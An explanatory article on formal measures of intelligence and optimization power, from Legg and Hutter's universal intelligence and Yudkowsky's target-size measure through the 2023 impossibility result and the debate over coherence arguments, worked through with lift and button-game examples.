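# Measuring how strongly an agent optimizes for its own inferred goals

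## Why the choice of goal changes an intelligence score

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in observations and acts on its surroundings, such as a person, a rat in a maze, a chess program, or a language model that runs commands on a computer. Most tests of an agent's ability fix a task in advance and score success at it. A smaller body of work tries to measure how strongly an agent acts to bring about the outcomes it prefers. Few agents come with a reliable statement of their preferences, so the measurer usually has to infer them from behaviour, and the score then depends on that inference. The work draws on decision theory, economics and the philosophy of mind. Much of the recent interest comes from research on AI safety, where one worry is a highly capable system that pursues something its makers did not ask for.

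Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI), gave an example of the problem in a post of 11 August 2025, *Measuring intelligence and reverse-engineering goals*. A paperclip maximizer, a stock example in the AI safety literature, is a machine that is very good at turning whatever it can reach into paperclips and has no other goal. A critic might call it stupid because it makes hardly any staples. The critic is right about the staple output, but that doesn't show that the machine is stupid. It could have made millions of staples if that had been its goal, and a staple maximizer of the same design would do just as badly on a paperclip test. Taylor objects to scoring intelligence by any one fixed goal, and she directs this objection at the best-known formal definition of machine intelligence.

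### Universal intelligence

That definition goes back to Legg and Hutter (2005), in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, who looked for what expert definitions of human intelligence have in common and came out with a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Two years later, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the same two researchers turned the phrase into a formula:

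Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, or more exactly its policy: the complete rule by which it turns what it has observed into actions. A thermostat's policy might be "heat below 19 degrees, otherwise stay off".
- μ is an environment, a rule that fixes how likely each next observation and reward is, given everything that has happened so far. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples someone tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many will land heads, and the agent keeps the coins if it guesses right.
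- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each single reward lies between 0 and 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A trillion random coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself.
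- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Every extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so simple environments dominate the sum. Legg and Hutter defend this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. No program can compute K in general, so Υ is a definition that cannot serve as a test as it stands. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) call the step from definition to test "not straightforward".

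None of this addresses Taylor's complaint, which is about V, the only part of the formula that involves the goal. V counts the reward that the environment gives the agent. Legg and Hutter deliberately put the goal in the environment. An agent with no goal would give a tester nothing to observe. Building the goal into the agent would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would exclude dogs, cats and many machines. So they used the method of an animal trainer, who gives a treat for the right behaviour and lets the animal work out what the treat was for. To test an agent for some ability, the tester writes an environment that rewards it. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) explicitly makes the same choice for practical reasons. Each environment produces a reward, and the intelligent agent's goal is to maximize it. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that always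 takes the action with the greatest expected reward, is at the top of the resulting scale.

An agent can then score low either because it is inflexible or because it doesn't want the reward. Legg and Hutter give a very low Υ to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails nearly everywhere else. They attribute this to inflexibility, which is surely right for Deep Blue. But a cat that has just eaten will also do badly on a test that rewards it with fish, and inflexibility has little to do with it. Legg and Hutter describe a similar problem in testing animals, warning that human testers may build their own motivations into a test and that reward-based tests mix up solving the task with finding out what the task is. Their formula has no term for an agent that has found out what the task is but doesn't want the reward.

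### Agents that avoid or ignore reward

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) shows exactly how low one kind of capable agent scores on this scale. The paper lets rewards run from −1 to 1, so that environments can punish as well as reward, and defines a "dual" for every agent. The dual acts as the original agent would if it mistook every reward for a punishment and every punishment for a reward. It is as capable as the original but uses that ability to minimize reward. Under a condition on the programming language, the paper proves that the dual's score is the original's score with the sign reversed.

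A simple example is a game in which an agent presses one of two buttons, A or B, ten times. In one version, each press of A gives a reward of 0.1 and each press of B gives a reward of −0.1. In the other version, the rewards are swapped. The agent does not know which version it is playing. A reward seeker tries A first, then stays with A if the reward was positive and otherwise switches to B for the remaining nine presses. Its dual, the reward avoider, also tries A first, but switches to B if the reward was positive and stays with A if it was negative. For comparison, a brick lying on button A presses A every time.

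| Agent | Total when A pays | Total when B pays | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward seeker | +1.0 | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Reward avoider | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.8 |
| Brick on A | +1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

If the shortest program for each version is 20 bits long, each has a weight of 2^(−20), about one millionth. The pair adds 1.8 millionths to the seeker's universal intelligence, subtracts the same amount from the avoider's and does not change the brick's.

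The general proof is similar. Every environment has a mirror image with the rewards reversed, and whatever an agent earns in an environment, its dual loses in the mirror image. If every environment has the same weight as its mirror image, the dual's total over all environments is the negative of the agent's. This equal weighting is the condition on the programming language. Alexander and Hutter meet it by making every program open with a keyword that sets whether positive numbers count as reward or punishment, so that reversing an environment never lengthens its program.

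The symmetry is neater with punishments, but the avoider also does badly without them. On Legg and Hutter's original scale, with 0.1 for the right button and nothing for the wrong one, the seeker collects 1.9 over the two versions, the brick 1.0 and the avoider 0.1. The avoider learns which button gives the reward just as fast as the seeker, yet it scores far below the brick. Legg and Hutter allow for this in an aside, where they call an agent that acts at random the least intelligent, at least among those not "actively trying to perform badly".

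Alexander and Hutter accept the negative score. If the measure is meant to capture how much reward an agent extracts on average, which is what matters to anyone who wants to use the agent to earn reward, then an agent that extracts punishment should score below zero. They also consider taking the absolute value of Υ, and compare this to a true-false test on which someone gets every answer wrong. That is as hard as getting every answer right, so one might assume the wrong answers were deliberate. They call the two versions equally valid, since the signed score measures performance and the unsigned score measures how consistently an agent pushes reward to one extreme or the other. They also construct a programming language that meets their condition and for which no procedure can determine, from an agent's program, whether its score is positive or negative. They leave open whether every such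 language has this defect.

The absolute value helps only agents that seek or avoid reward, and the paperclip maximizer does neither. An example is the same game with a lamp added. One of the two buttons lights the lamp while pressed, and which button does so is independent of which one pays. An agent that only wants the lamp lit tries A first, stays with A if the lamp comes on, and otherwise switches to B. When A lights the lamp, the agent presses A ten times and earns 1.0 if A pays or −1.0 if B pays. When B lights the lamp, it earns −0.8 if A pays or 0.8 if B pays. These four scores sum to zero, with or without the minus sign. Alexander and Hutter derive from their theorem that, given the same condition, every agent whose actions ignore reward scores zero.

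Yet the lamp lover is good at keeping the lamp on. The lamp is on for an average of 9.5 out of ten presses, compared with 5 for random pressing, the reward seeker and the brick. Scoring the game by reward makes the lamp lover look like a brick, while scoring it by light makes the reward seeker look like one. Taylor's staple critic illustrates the same point without numbers.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals can be. Alexander and Hutter note that the absolute value of Υ fits this thesis better than the signed score, but the fit is still poor. Under either version, a capable agent whose goal is unrelated to reward scores high only if collecting reward happens to serve that goal, so the thesis would fail merely because of how intelligence is scored. Discussing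 capable agents with unusual goals therefore requires a different measure.

### Scoring an agent against its own goal

Scoring forecasts does not raise this difficulty. If Anyone Builds It's *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to a book on the dangers of advanced AI, points out that good predictors tend to agree with each other because there is one reality to check predictions against. But two minds that are both excellent at steering the world may steer it to different places. The natural response is to score each agent by how well it achieves its own goal, which requires knowing both what the goal is and how strongly the agent pursues it. In the lamp game, the goal is light, and 9.5 light presses out of ten, against a chance level of 5, is a crude measure of how strongly the agent pursues it. This measure is meaningless if the goal is unknown. A measurer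 who thought the same agent wanted darkness would record 0.5 dark presses out of ten and conclude that it was hopeless at getting what it wanted.

A goal can be written down in several ways, which carry different amounts of information. All of them start from outcomes, the ways the world can turn out, divided up however the measurer chooses. A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worst to best and allows ties, for example tea above coffee and coffee level with water. A utility function gives each outcome, or each whole history, a number that is higher the more the agent prefers it, such as the number of paperclips in existence at the end of the century. The numbers matter when the agent has to gamble, because an ordering alone doesn't determine whether an even chance of ten paperclips is better than four for certain. A reward function gives a number to each state and action, and these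 are added up over time. In a maze it might subtract one point for every move until the exit, so that the shortest route has the highest total. Universal intelligence also uses rewards, but the tester's environment supplies them, whereas measuring the agent's own goal requires finding a reward function that belongs to the agent.

An agent that counts each paperclip as one point and an agent that counts each as a million points will make the same choices, but if the score were the utility achieved, the second agent would appear a million times more intelligent. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives this as the reason why Legg and Hutter's measure covers only agents whose utility is the environment's reward. A measure that lifts this restriction, which Taylor objects to, needs another way to put all agents on a common scale. One way is to use only each agent's preference ordering and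 count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the agent reached, with fewer such outcomes giving a higher score.

One could look for an agent's goal inside the agent, but most proposals infer it from behaviour. The usual justification is what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by attributing beliefs and goals to it. A chess player takes this stance when she expects the computer to protect its queen because it wants to win and knows the queen is under attack, and her prediction is usually good whatever happens in the circuits. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) traces the idea to philosophers such as Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Dennett, and to the economics of John von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern and Leonard Savage in the 1940s, all of whom stressed how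 much one can explain and predict by assigning goals to an agent. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical. It argues that such attributions rest on assumptions built into how the measurer formalizes goals and agents, including the assumption that one can list the possible goals.

Taylor prefers to avoid attributing a goal to the agent, and proposes rating agents by how well they obtain things that are useful for almost any goal. To identify the goal itself, one can use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Suppose a commuter drives home along the river every evening, although the motorway is ten minutes faster. A program might infer a reward function in which the view is worth more than ten minutes. But the same drives would also fit a commuter who wants to get home fast and has never heard of the motorway.

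## Optimization power as the size of the target hit

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimization by counting the outcomes that an agent likes at least as much as the one it reached. He sketched the idea in the blog post *Optimization* (2008) and set it out more fully later that year in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). On this view, those outcomes are the agent's target, and a strong agent hits a small target in a large space of possibilities.

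### Counting the outcomes

Say a robot rolls into the lift of an eight-storey building and comes out on floor 7. There are eight outcomes, one per floor, and the robot wants to be as high up as possible. The calculation takes four steps:

1. Rank the outcomes by the robot's preferences. Floor 8 comes first, floor 7 second, and floor 1 last.
2. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one reached. There are two, floors 7 and 8.
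3. Divide by the number of all outcomes. Two out of eight is 1/4, so a lift that stopped at random would do this well one time in four.
4. Take the negative base-2 logarithm. −log₂(1/4) is 2, so the robot has exerted 2 bits of optimization power.

As a formula, for an outcome x:

OP(x) = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as x / number of all outcomes)

Every extra bit halves the target, so 20 bits correspond to a target of about one in a million. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because the fractions soon become too small to work with easily. His example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains very roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms are a car of any kind. The logarithm also means that the bits from independent achievements add up. If the robot reaches floor 7 in two separate buildings, 4 of the 64 pairs of floors are at least as good in both buildings,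 which gives 4 bits, 2 for each building.

Equal counting treats every floor as equally likely. The more general version uses a baseline distribution p, the probabilities of the outcomes if nothing were optimizing:

OP(x) = −log₂ Σ p(y), summed over every outcome y at least as good as x

Optimization power is then how unlikely it is, in bits, to do at least this well without any optimization. If an idle lift waits on floor 7 or 8 half the time anyway, the sum is 1/2 and the robot's ride counts as 1 bit instead of 2.

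The table shows each floor's score under three preference orderings and, in the last column, under the changed baseline. That baseline assigns a probability of 1/4 to each of floors 7 and 8 and 1/12 to every other floor.

| Floor reached | Wants to be high | Wants to be low | Likes floors 5 to 8 equally, then higher over lower | Wants to be high, idle lift often waits on 7 or 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
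| 8 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.19 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.42 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 1.42 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Yudkowsky does not expect anyone to calculate exact figures for real problems. He compares the measure to exact Bayesian updating, an ideal that practical methods approximate. The measure requires a consistent preference ordering. If a robot preferred floor 8 to floor 7, floor 7 to floor 6 and floor 6 to floor 8, there would be no set of "at least as good" floors to count.

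The phrase "optimization power" is also used more loosely. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use it for Legg and Hutter's notion of achieving goals in many environments, and *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) criticizes Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for never properly defining it.

### Comparing agents with different goals

Because the score uses only the ordering, it puts all agents on one scale, whatever units their utilities come in. But it compares how improbable the agents' results are rather than how fully they get what they want. A robot that likes the top four floors equally can never score more than 1 bit, even if it is completely satisfied every time. A robot that ranks each floor separately scores 2 bits when it reaches its second choice. The two robots could be identical apart from their preferences, and equally good at operating lifts.

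Dividing each score by the highest score that the agent's preferences allow would give the easily pleased robot the maximum, but it would also remove the information about target size that the measure was meant to capture. An agent that wanted heads and won a single coin toss would get the same maximum score as one that hit a target of one in a trillion.

A high score therefore means the agent ended up somewhere it likes and would have been unlikely to reach by default. A low score is harder to interpret, because the agent may be weak, its goal may be undemanding, or the measurer may have the wrong ordering. The ride to floor 7 scores 2 bits if the robot likes heights, 0.19 if it likes the ground, and 3 if floor 7 is its favourite. Whatever the agent does, some ordering gives it the top score.

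### Scoring plans

The robot may also have been lucky. Yudkowsky scores the choice separately from the result by calculating the share of all possible plans whose expected utility is at least as high as the chosen plan's. Expected utility is the average utility of a plan's possible results, weighted by their probabilities, so this version needs a utility function and not only an ordering of results.

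In the lift example, suppose the robot has eight plans, one per button, and its utility is the floor number. Buttons 1 to 7 work. Button 8 works half the time and otherwise sends the lift to floor 1, so its expected utility is 4.5. Pressing 7 is the best plan and scores 3 bits, although arriving on floor 7 scores only 2. Pressing 8 is the fourth-best plan, after 7, 6 and 5, and scores 1 bit even when the robot reaches floor 8. Changing the utility values can change which plan is best without changing the ranking of the floors. If floor 8 were worth 20 points, for example, button 8 would have an expected utility of 10.5 and become the best plan.

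The measurer has to supply the probabilities, and a clever agent may have better ones. If a mechanic repaired button 8 this morning, pressing it may now be the best plan. A robot that knows about the repair and presses the button should get 3 bits, but a measurer who doesn't know will credit it with only 1. *Optimization* describes a warning sign of this error, which is that the agent keeps achieving a higher average utility than the measurer's probabilities predict.

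*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) scores an action without counting plans, by averaging the bits of the outcomes it may lead to. Button 7 gets 2 bits and the faulty button 8 gets 1.5, the average of 3 and 0. This method needs only the agent's ordering of outcomes, but it can rank actions differently from the agent. When floor 8 is worth 20 points, pressing 8 serves the robot's goals better than pressing 7 but gets a lower score.

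### The choice of outcomes and baseline

The score depends on what the measurer counts as a separate outcome. If floors 1 to 4 are lumped together as "the lower half", there are five outcomes, and reaching floor 7 scores 1.32 bits. If the building has a hundred basement levels and each one counts, reaching floor 7 scores 5.75 bits. Using a baseline distribution fixes this, because splitting an outcome into parts doesn't change their total probability, but the score then depends heavily on where the baseline comes from.

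In *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, Alex Altair (2012) could not work out what "in the absence of" an optimizer should mean. It could mean that the agent's matter is gone, or that the matter is there but inactive, and it isn't clear what counts as doing nothing. Altair found absence easier to imagine for a program in a box than for evolution or a forest fire.

It isn't trivial even for the robot. If nobody else is in the building, the lift would stay on floor 1 without the robot, so floors 7 and 8 have probability zero and the score is infinite. The measurer can avoid this by allowing for a small chance that the lift malfunctions and goes up by itself. A chance of one in a thousand gives about 10 bits and a chance of one in a million gives about 20, so the score mostly reflects the measurer's guess about how likely a malfunction is.

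A commenter on Altair's post suggested replacing the agent's output with random noise. For the robot, this means pressing a random button, and the ride earns 2 bits again if the buttons work. This baseline separates ability from physical power, since a paralysed person doesn't score lower merely for being unable to raise an arm. Altair had considered it but was not convinced, because many optimizers have no clear output channel, giving all outputs equal weight needs justification, and random outputs can be very destructive. For example, a car with random controls hits things, so a parked car would score fairly well at avoiding accidents when compared with that baseline.

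Learning how an agent works doesn't lower its score, because the probabilities are conditional on there being no optimizer. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* worried that it should, since it makes the agent's success less surprising. But knowing the robot's program, for example, doesn't change what the lift would do without the robot.

The harder problem is removing the agent from one's picture of the world. *Meaning and Agency*, which a commenter quotes at length under *Optimisation Measures* (2023), discusses Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving him to an airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive. The natural baseline is a car that turns at random. But because he believes the friend is competent, he expects the car to arrive on time whichever turns it takes. To get the baseline, he has to forget the friend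 and keep all his other beliefs, which requires knowing where the agent begins and ends. *Meaning and Agency* concludes that the measure is more of a sanity check on agents one has already located than a method for locating them. This seems right to me for the lift, where the robot is easy to remove. Having to locate the agent first is a real limitation for something like evolution, which has no obvious boundary.

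### Surprise as evidence

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky also argues that an outcome that would be very surprising without an optimizer is strong evidence for one. A commenter objected that this repeats a familiar mistake with p-values. Optimization power uses a tail probability, the chance of an outcome at least this good under the baseline, whereas Bayesian evidence is a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of exactly this outcome with and without an optimizer.

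An outcome can score well above zero bits and still be evidence that no optimizer was at work. Suppose a working robot reaches floor 8 90% of the time and otherwise ends up on any of the other seven floors with equal probability. It then reaches floor 7 about 1.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a lift that stops at random. Finding the robot on floor 7 is therefore almost nine times as likely if it is broken, even though the ride scores 2 bits. In the commenter's example, the optimizer was known to exert at least 100 bits, so a 10-bit outcome would be evidence against its presence.

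The commenter agreed that Yudkowsky's inference works if an optimizer is equally likely to exert any number of bits, but thought that this assumption should be stated. Despite the objection, the measure still describes how far up the ordering an outcome lies. But inferring an optimizer from the bits also requires some view of how strong the optimizer would be.

### Effort, resources and wealth

Opening a six-dial lock with a million possible codes scores 19.9 bits, whether a thief tries the codes one by one, listens to the mechanism, or pays the owner for the code. Early readers of *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that the measure ignores differences like these. One asked what distinguishes optimization power from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. Another complained that the formula leaves out the number of trials. A commenter on *Optimization* pointed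 out that without some limit on resources, the best method is usually to search through everything.

Yudkowsky distinguishes optimization power from intelligence, which he defines as "efficient cross-domain optimization". He measures efficiency by dividing optimization power by the resources used or, in the summary of *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008), by the amount of prior optimization that went into the system. He includes "cross-domain" because he doesn't equate intelligence with optimization power in one arbitrary domain. On this definition, evolution is stupid by human standards. It produced the butterfly, which engineers can't yet build, but it used a global ecosystem and vastly more time than they do.

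Dividing bits by the number of tries does expose brute force, but the result depends on the lock as well as the method. A thief who tries the codes in order needs about 500,000 tries on average to open the six-dial lock, or 0.00004 bits per try. On a three-dial lock, which has a thousand codes, the same method yields about 0.02 bits per try, 500 times as much.

It is also unclear what to divide by. A comment on *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky's follow-up on this question, argues that something is a resource only if spending it comes at the expense of another goal. What counts as a resource then depends on the agent's ultimate goal, and dividing by resources makes sense only for intermediate goals. For example, a thief who cares about money will rank "safe open, no bribe paid" above "safe open, bribe paid". If the outcomes are described in that much detail, the ranking already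 accounts for the bribe, so dividing by its cost would count it twice.

Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, had doubts about the undivided measure on other points but defended it on this one. He argued in the comments that it already accounts for resource use implicitly, because a program that spends all its time calculating and achieves nothing scores zero. His critic replied that the score of an exhaustive search would then depend on whether it ran for ten minutes or ten years. Armstrong saw no problem with that if the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, and agreed that the definition fails for an algorithm considered in the abstract. I think this is the cleanest reading of the measure. Under it, the score measures what a system brought about in its actual circumstances, so a rich thief who buys the code has more optimization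 power than a brilliant one who can't open the lock.

Even with equal resources, bits are a poor measure of how sophisticated a method is. Another commenter on Armstrong's post compared two tasks. The first is to find the number that must be added to x to give z, which takes one subtraction. The second is to find an assignment of true and false that gives a logical formula a required value, for which no fast general method is known. The tasks can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at either, and then a pocket calculator that solves the first scores as many bits as a powerful solver that solves the second.

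Yudkowsky accepts that difficulty is separate from optimization power. A problem that is hard for one mind can be easy for another, and people discount any solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would find it hard. They also don't judge a program game by game. Deep Blue solved a new optimization problem in every chess game, but its programmers made a one-time effort. He concludes that impressiveness to humans is more complicated than optimization power and can't be defined without saying a lot about humans.

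### How much better the outcome is

Armstrong objected that the measure captures how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. A solution might take ten thousand more bits to find than the best human one yet be only slightly better, and he saw no reason to fear an AI that found it. Commenters attributed this to the problem rather than the measure. If half of all strategies have at least a 99% chance of success, the first bit of optimization gets an agent to at least 99%, and another hundred bits can add at most one percentage point.

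That reply explains why many bits may bring little benefit, but it doesn't recover the missing information. The robot on floor 7 scores 2 bits whether floor 8 would have been slightly nicer or a thousand times better. Altair describes the same loss using two optimizers that reach equally good outcomes, with the same probability of a better outcome for each. If the second could have reached far better outcomes, its result seems less impressive, yet the scores are equal. Orderings also make it hard to judge a whole history, because ranks can't be added. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) notes that one can only take a quantile of the ranks reached over time, such as the median, and that the measurer must also choose which quantile to use.

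As a remedy, Altair proposed dividing the rate at which expected utility changes by the size of expected utility. For a single action, this becomes the gain in expected utility over the baseline divided by the size of the baseline's expected utility. The result depends on where the utility scale starts counting from zero. Suppose a lift stops at random on floors numbered 1 to 8, and utility is the floor number. The baseline average is 4.5, so arriving on floor 7 scores 2.5/4.5, or 0.56. If the floors are numbered from 0 instead, the same ride scores 2.5/3.5, or 0.71. Altair thought that having no resources at all might be a natural zero, but a utility function in the standard theory has no natural zero.

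### The 2023 desiderata and the impossibility result

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* looked for a measure that would do for optimization what Claude Shannon's theory did for information, and that would use utilities without depending on their units. One candidate measures every utility from the worst outcome and calculates the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. With floor numbers as utilities, floor 7 earns 1.11 bits. The post rejects this candidate because an imaginary outcome with zero probability can change the score. It claims that a terrible imaginary outcome can make the score arbitrarily low, but its formula gives the reverse effect in the lift. Adding a crash worth −1,000 points, which never happens, raises the score to almost exactly the 2 bits of the plain count. The objection still holds, because an outcome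 that can't occur should not affect the score in either direction.

The post also examines John Wentworth's result, which translates maximizing expected utility into minimizing a quantity measured in bits. But each extra bit equals one extra unit of expected utility, so a robot that counts a million points per floor would get a million times as many bits as one that counts a single point per floor.

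Three months later, *Optimisation Measures* stated the requirements formally. It takes a finite set of outcomes, a baseline distribution p, the distribution pₐ that results from an action a, and a utility function u. A measure OP(p, pₐ, u) should meet six formal conditions:

1. Continuity: small changes in p, pₐ or u never make the score jump.
2. Invariance under scaling: multiplying all utilities by the same positive number changes nothing.
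3. Invariance under translation: adding the same number to all utilities changes nothing.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility: an action that leaves expected utility at the baseline level scores zero.
5. Strict monotonicity: an action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. Convex-linearity: if the agent randomizes between two actions, the score is the average of their scores, weighted by their probabilities.

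A seventh, informal condition asks that the measure be "interesting and not weird", and in particular that it not simply restate expected utility. The theorem is that a measure meets the six formal conditions if and only if it has the form

OP(p, pₐ, u) = the expected value under pₐ of rep(p, [u])

Here [u] is the set of all utility functions obtained from u by positive scaling and translation, and rep is a continuous rule that picks a member of this set whose expected value under p is zero. Any such measure is therefore expected utility with its zero at the baseline and some choice of unit. One possible unit is the gap between the best and worst outcomes, which gives floor 7 a score of (7 − 4.5)/7, or 0.36.

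Strictly, the conditions must exclude an agent that is indifferent among all outcomes. Shrinking any agent's u towards zero gradually makes the agent indifferent, but its score stays the same under condition 2, so continuity would make every score zero.

"Impossibility" is slightly too strong a word, because the conflict is with the seventh condition, which is informal. A unit that depends subtly on p and u might still yield an interesting measure. *Optimisation Measures* calls the theorem only "moderately strong evidence" that no such measure exists.

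Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over outcomes, meets conditions 2, 3 and 6 and fails the rest, and the lift shows each failure:

- Continuity fails because, if the robot gradually comes to like floor 6 as much as floor 7, the score for reaching floor 7 stays at 2 bits and then drops to 1.42 at the moment of the tie.
- Condition 4 fails because a lift that stops at random, with no optimizer at all, earns 1.09 bits on average.
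- Monotonicity fails in the case of the faulty button 8, where the action with the higher expected utility scores lower.

A score of zero bits corresponds to the worst outcome, not to chance.

The proposal in *Optimisation Measures*, which it credits to the researcher Scott Garrabrant, gives up condition 6. It asks for the smallest disturbance of the baseline that would achieve an expected utility at least as high as the agent achieved. As its measure of disturbance it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

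OP⁺ = the minimum of D(p‖p′) over all distributions p′ whose expected utility is at least that of pₐ

If expected utility falls, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance that would restore the baseline level. An agent gets no credit for unnecessary changes, since only the smallest disturbance that does equally well counts. A robot certain to reach floor 7 scores about 1.07 bits against a lift that stops at random, and the random lift itself scores zero. The measure meets the first five conditions. Oddly, a robot certain to reach floor 8 scores infinity, because only a distribution that rules out every other floor does as well, and this divergence is infinite whenever p′ rules out something that p allows.

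A commenter under *Optimisation Measures* objected to conditions 4 and 5 with the example of someone who wants money and can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. Under these conditions, the job must score higher if it pays better, even though the robbery may be much harder. The reply was that measuring difficulty would be reasonable, but that one may want to give credit only for useful optimization.

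By then, Altair was arguing that optimization should be defined by orderings alone. On his view, optimization is movement up an ordering, and utility functions become relevant only for agents that have to choose between gambles. If he is right, it matters little that Yudkowsky's measure fails conditions about expected utility.

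## Any behaviour is optimal for some utility function

Every possible behaviour is optimal for some utility function. If a measurer inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour may pick any utility function, they can therefore always find one that the behaviour optimizes. The behaviour is evidence of optimization only once the measurer has ruled out some utility functions.

### Three constructions

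The first construction assigns utilities to whole histories, where a history is the full record of what an agent observed and did. In the ten-press game, the brick lying on button A produced a history with ten presses of A. If that history has a utility of 1 and every other history has a utility of 0, the brick did as well as possible. The same argument works for any other sequence of presses, such as ABBABAAABB. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* uses the same idea when it says that, whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates its actual history above all others.

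The second, even simpler construction gives every history the same utility, say 5. No behaviour is then better than any other, so whatever the agent does is optimal.

The third keeps a sensible goal and changes the beliefs. Suppose the measurer decides that the brick wants the lamp lit, in a game where only button B lights it. Ten presses of A are still optimal if the brick believes that pressing B would set off a bomb. The brick never presses B, so its behaviour can't rule out this belief.

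All three constructions make a score meaningless. If we count each sequence of presses as an outcome and take random pressing as the baseline, there are 1,024 outcomes, and the brick's target under the first construction contains only one of them. The brick therefore exerts 10 bits of optimization power, the maximum possible in this game. The reward seeker, the lamp lover and even a toddler hitting the buttons at random also get 10 bits, each with a utility function constructed to fit its behaviour. The constant utility function gives all of them 0 bits, because every sequence is at least as good as the one they produced. But on any measure of how close an agent came to the best it could have achieved, it gives them all full marks, along with a rock lying on a hillside.

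A similar construction works even when we know the agent's complete policy, which includes what it would have done if events had gone differently. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave this version in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). The agent earns one point whenever it takes the action its policy prescribes for its current situation, and nothing otherwise. An agent that follows its policy earns the point at every step, so no other policy can do better.

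This version needs a small change if the agent's actions affect how long the game lasts. Suppose that pressing A ends the game, and that the agent's policy is to press A on the first turn but B on every later turn if the game continues. Following the policy earns 1 point. Pressing B on the first turn, against the policy, earns nothing on that turn but 1 point on each of the nine that follow. Giving no points after the first departure from the policy fixes this, because the deviation then earns 0.

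### The debate over coherence arguments

Shah used the construction in a debate about advanced AI. According to coherence arguments, an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will harm itself by its own standards. A common example is a traveller who prefers each city to the last, and so pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveller ends up back in San Francisco with $150 less.

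The best-known theorem in this area, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, concerns preferences among gambles. It has four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
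- Independence: replacing part of both A and B with the same chance of a third gamble doesn't change which of them the agent prefers.

If an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value the agent always maximizes. The theorem can be seen as a way to describe preferences briefly. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs to compare, but if the agent's preferences are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes describes them all. There are infinitely many gambles over those outcomes, yet ten numbers, one utility for each outcome, are still enough to determine the agent's preference between any two.

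The argument about AI then claims that a very capable agent will not let itself be drained like the traveller, or at least that humans won't be able to predict when it will, so they should expect it to look like a maximizer of expected utility. Many readers further concluded that such an agent will be goal-directed in the everyday sense, with long-term plans and reasons to gather resources. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) rejects the argument's first step, denying that any theorem shows that an agent must maximize expected utility or else be liable to choose strategies that are worse than some available alternative.

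Shah accepts the theorem but rejects the last step. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), condensed the reasoning into two premises: any behaviour maximizes some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. So maximizing some utility function doesn't make an agent goal-directed. Fernandez called this argument sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals.

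Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A. Both maximize a utility function of the trivial kind. Nobody can use a series of trades to drain the twitching robot's resources, because it has no preferences to exploit. The robot might even be intelligent in some sense, since part of it could predict the future very accurately without affecting what the robot does.

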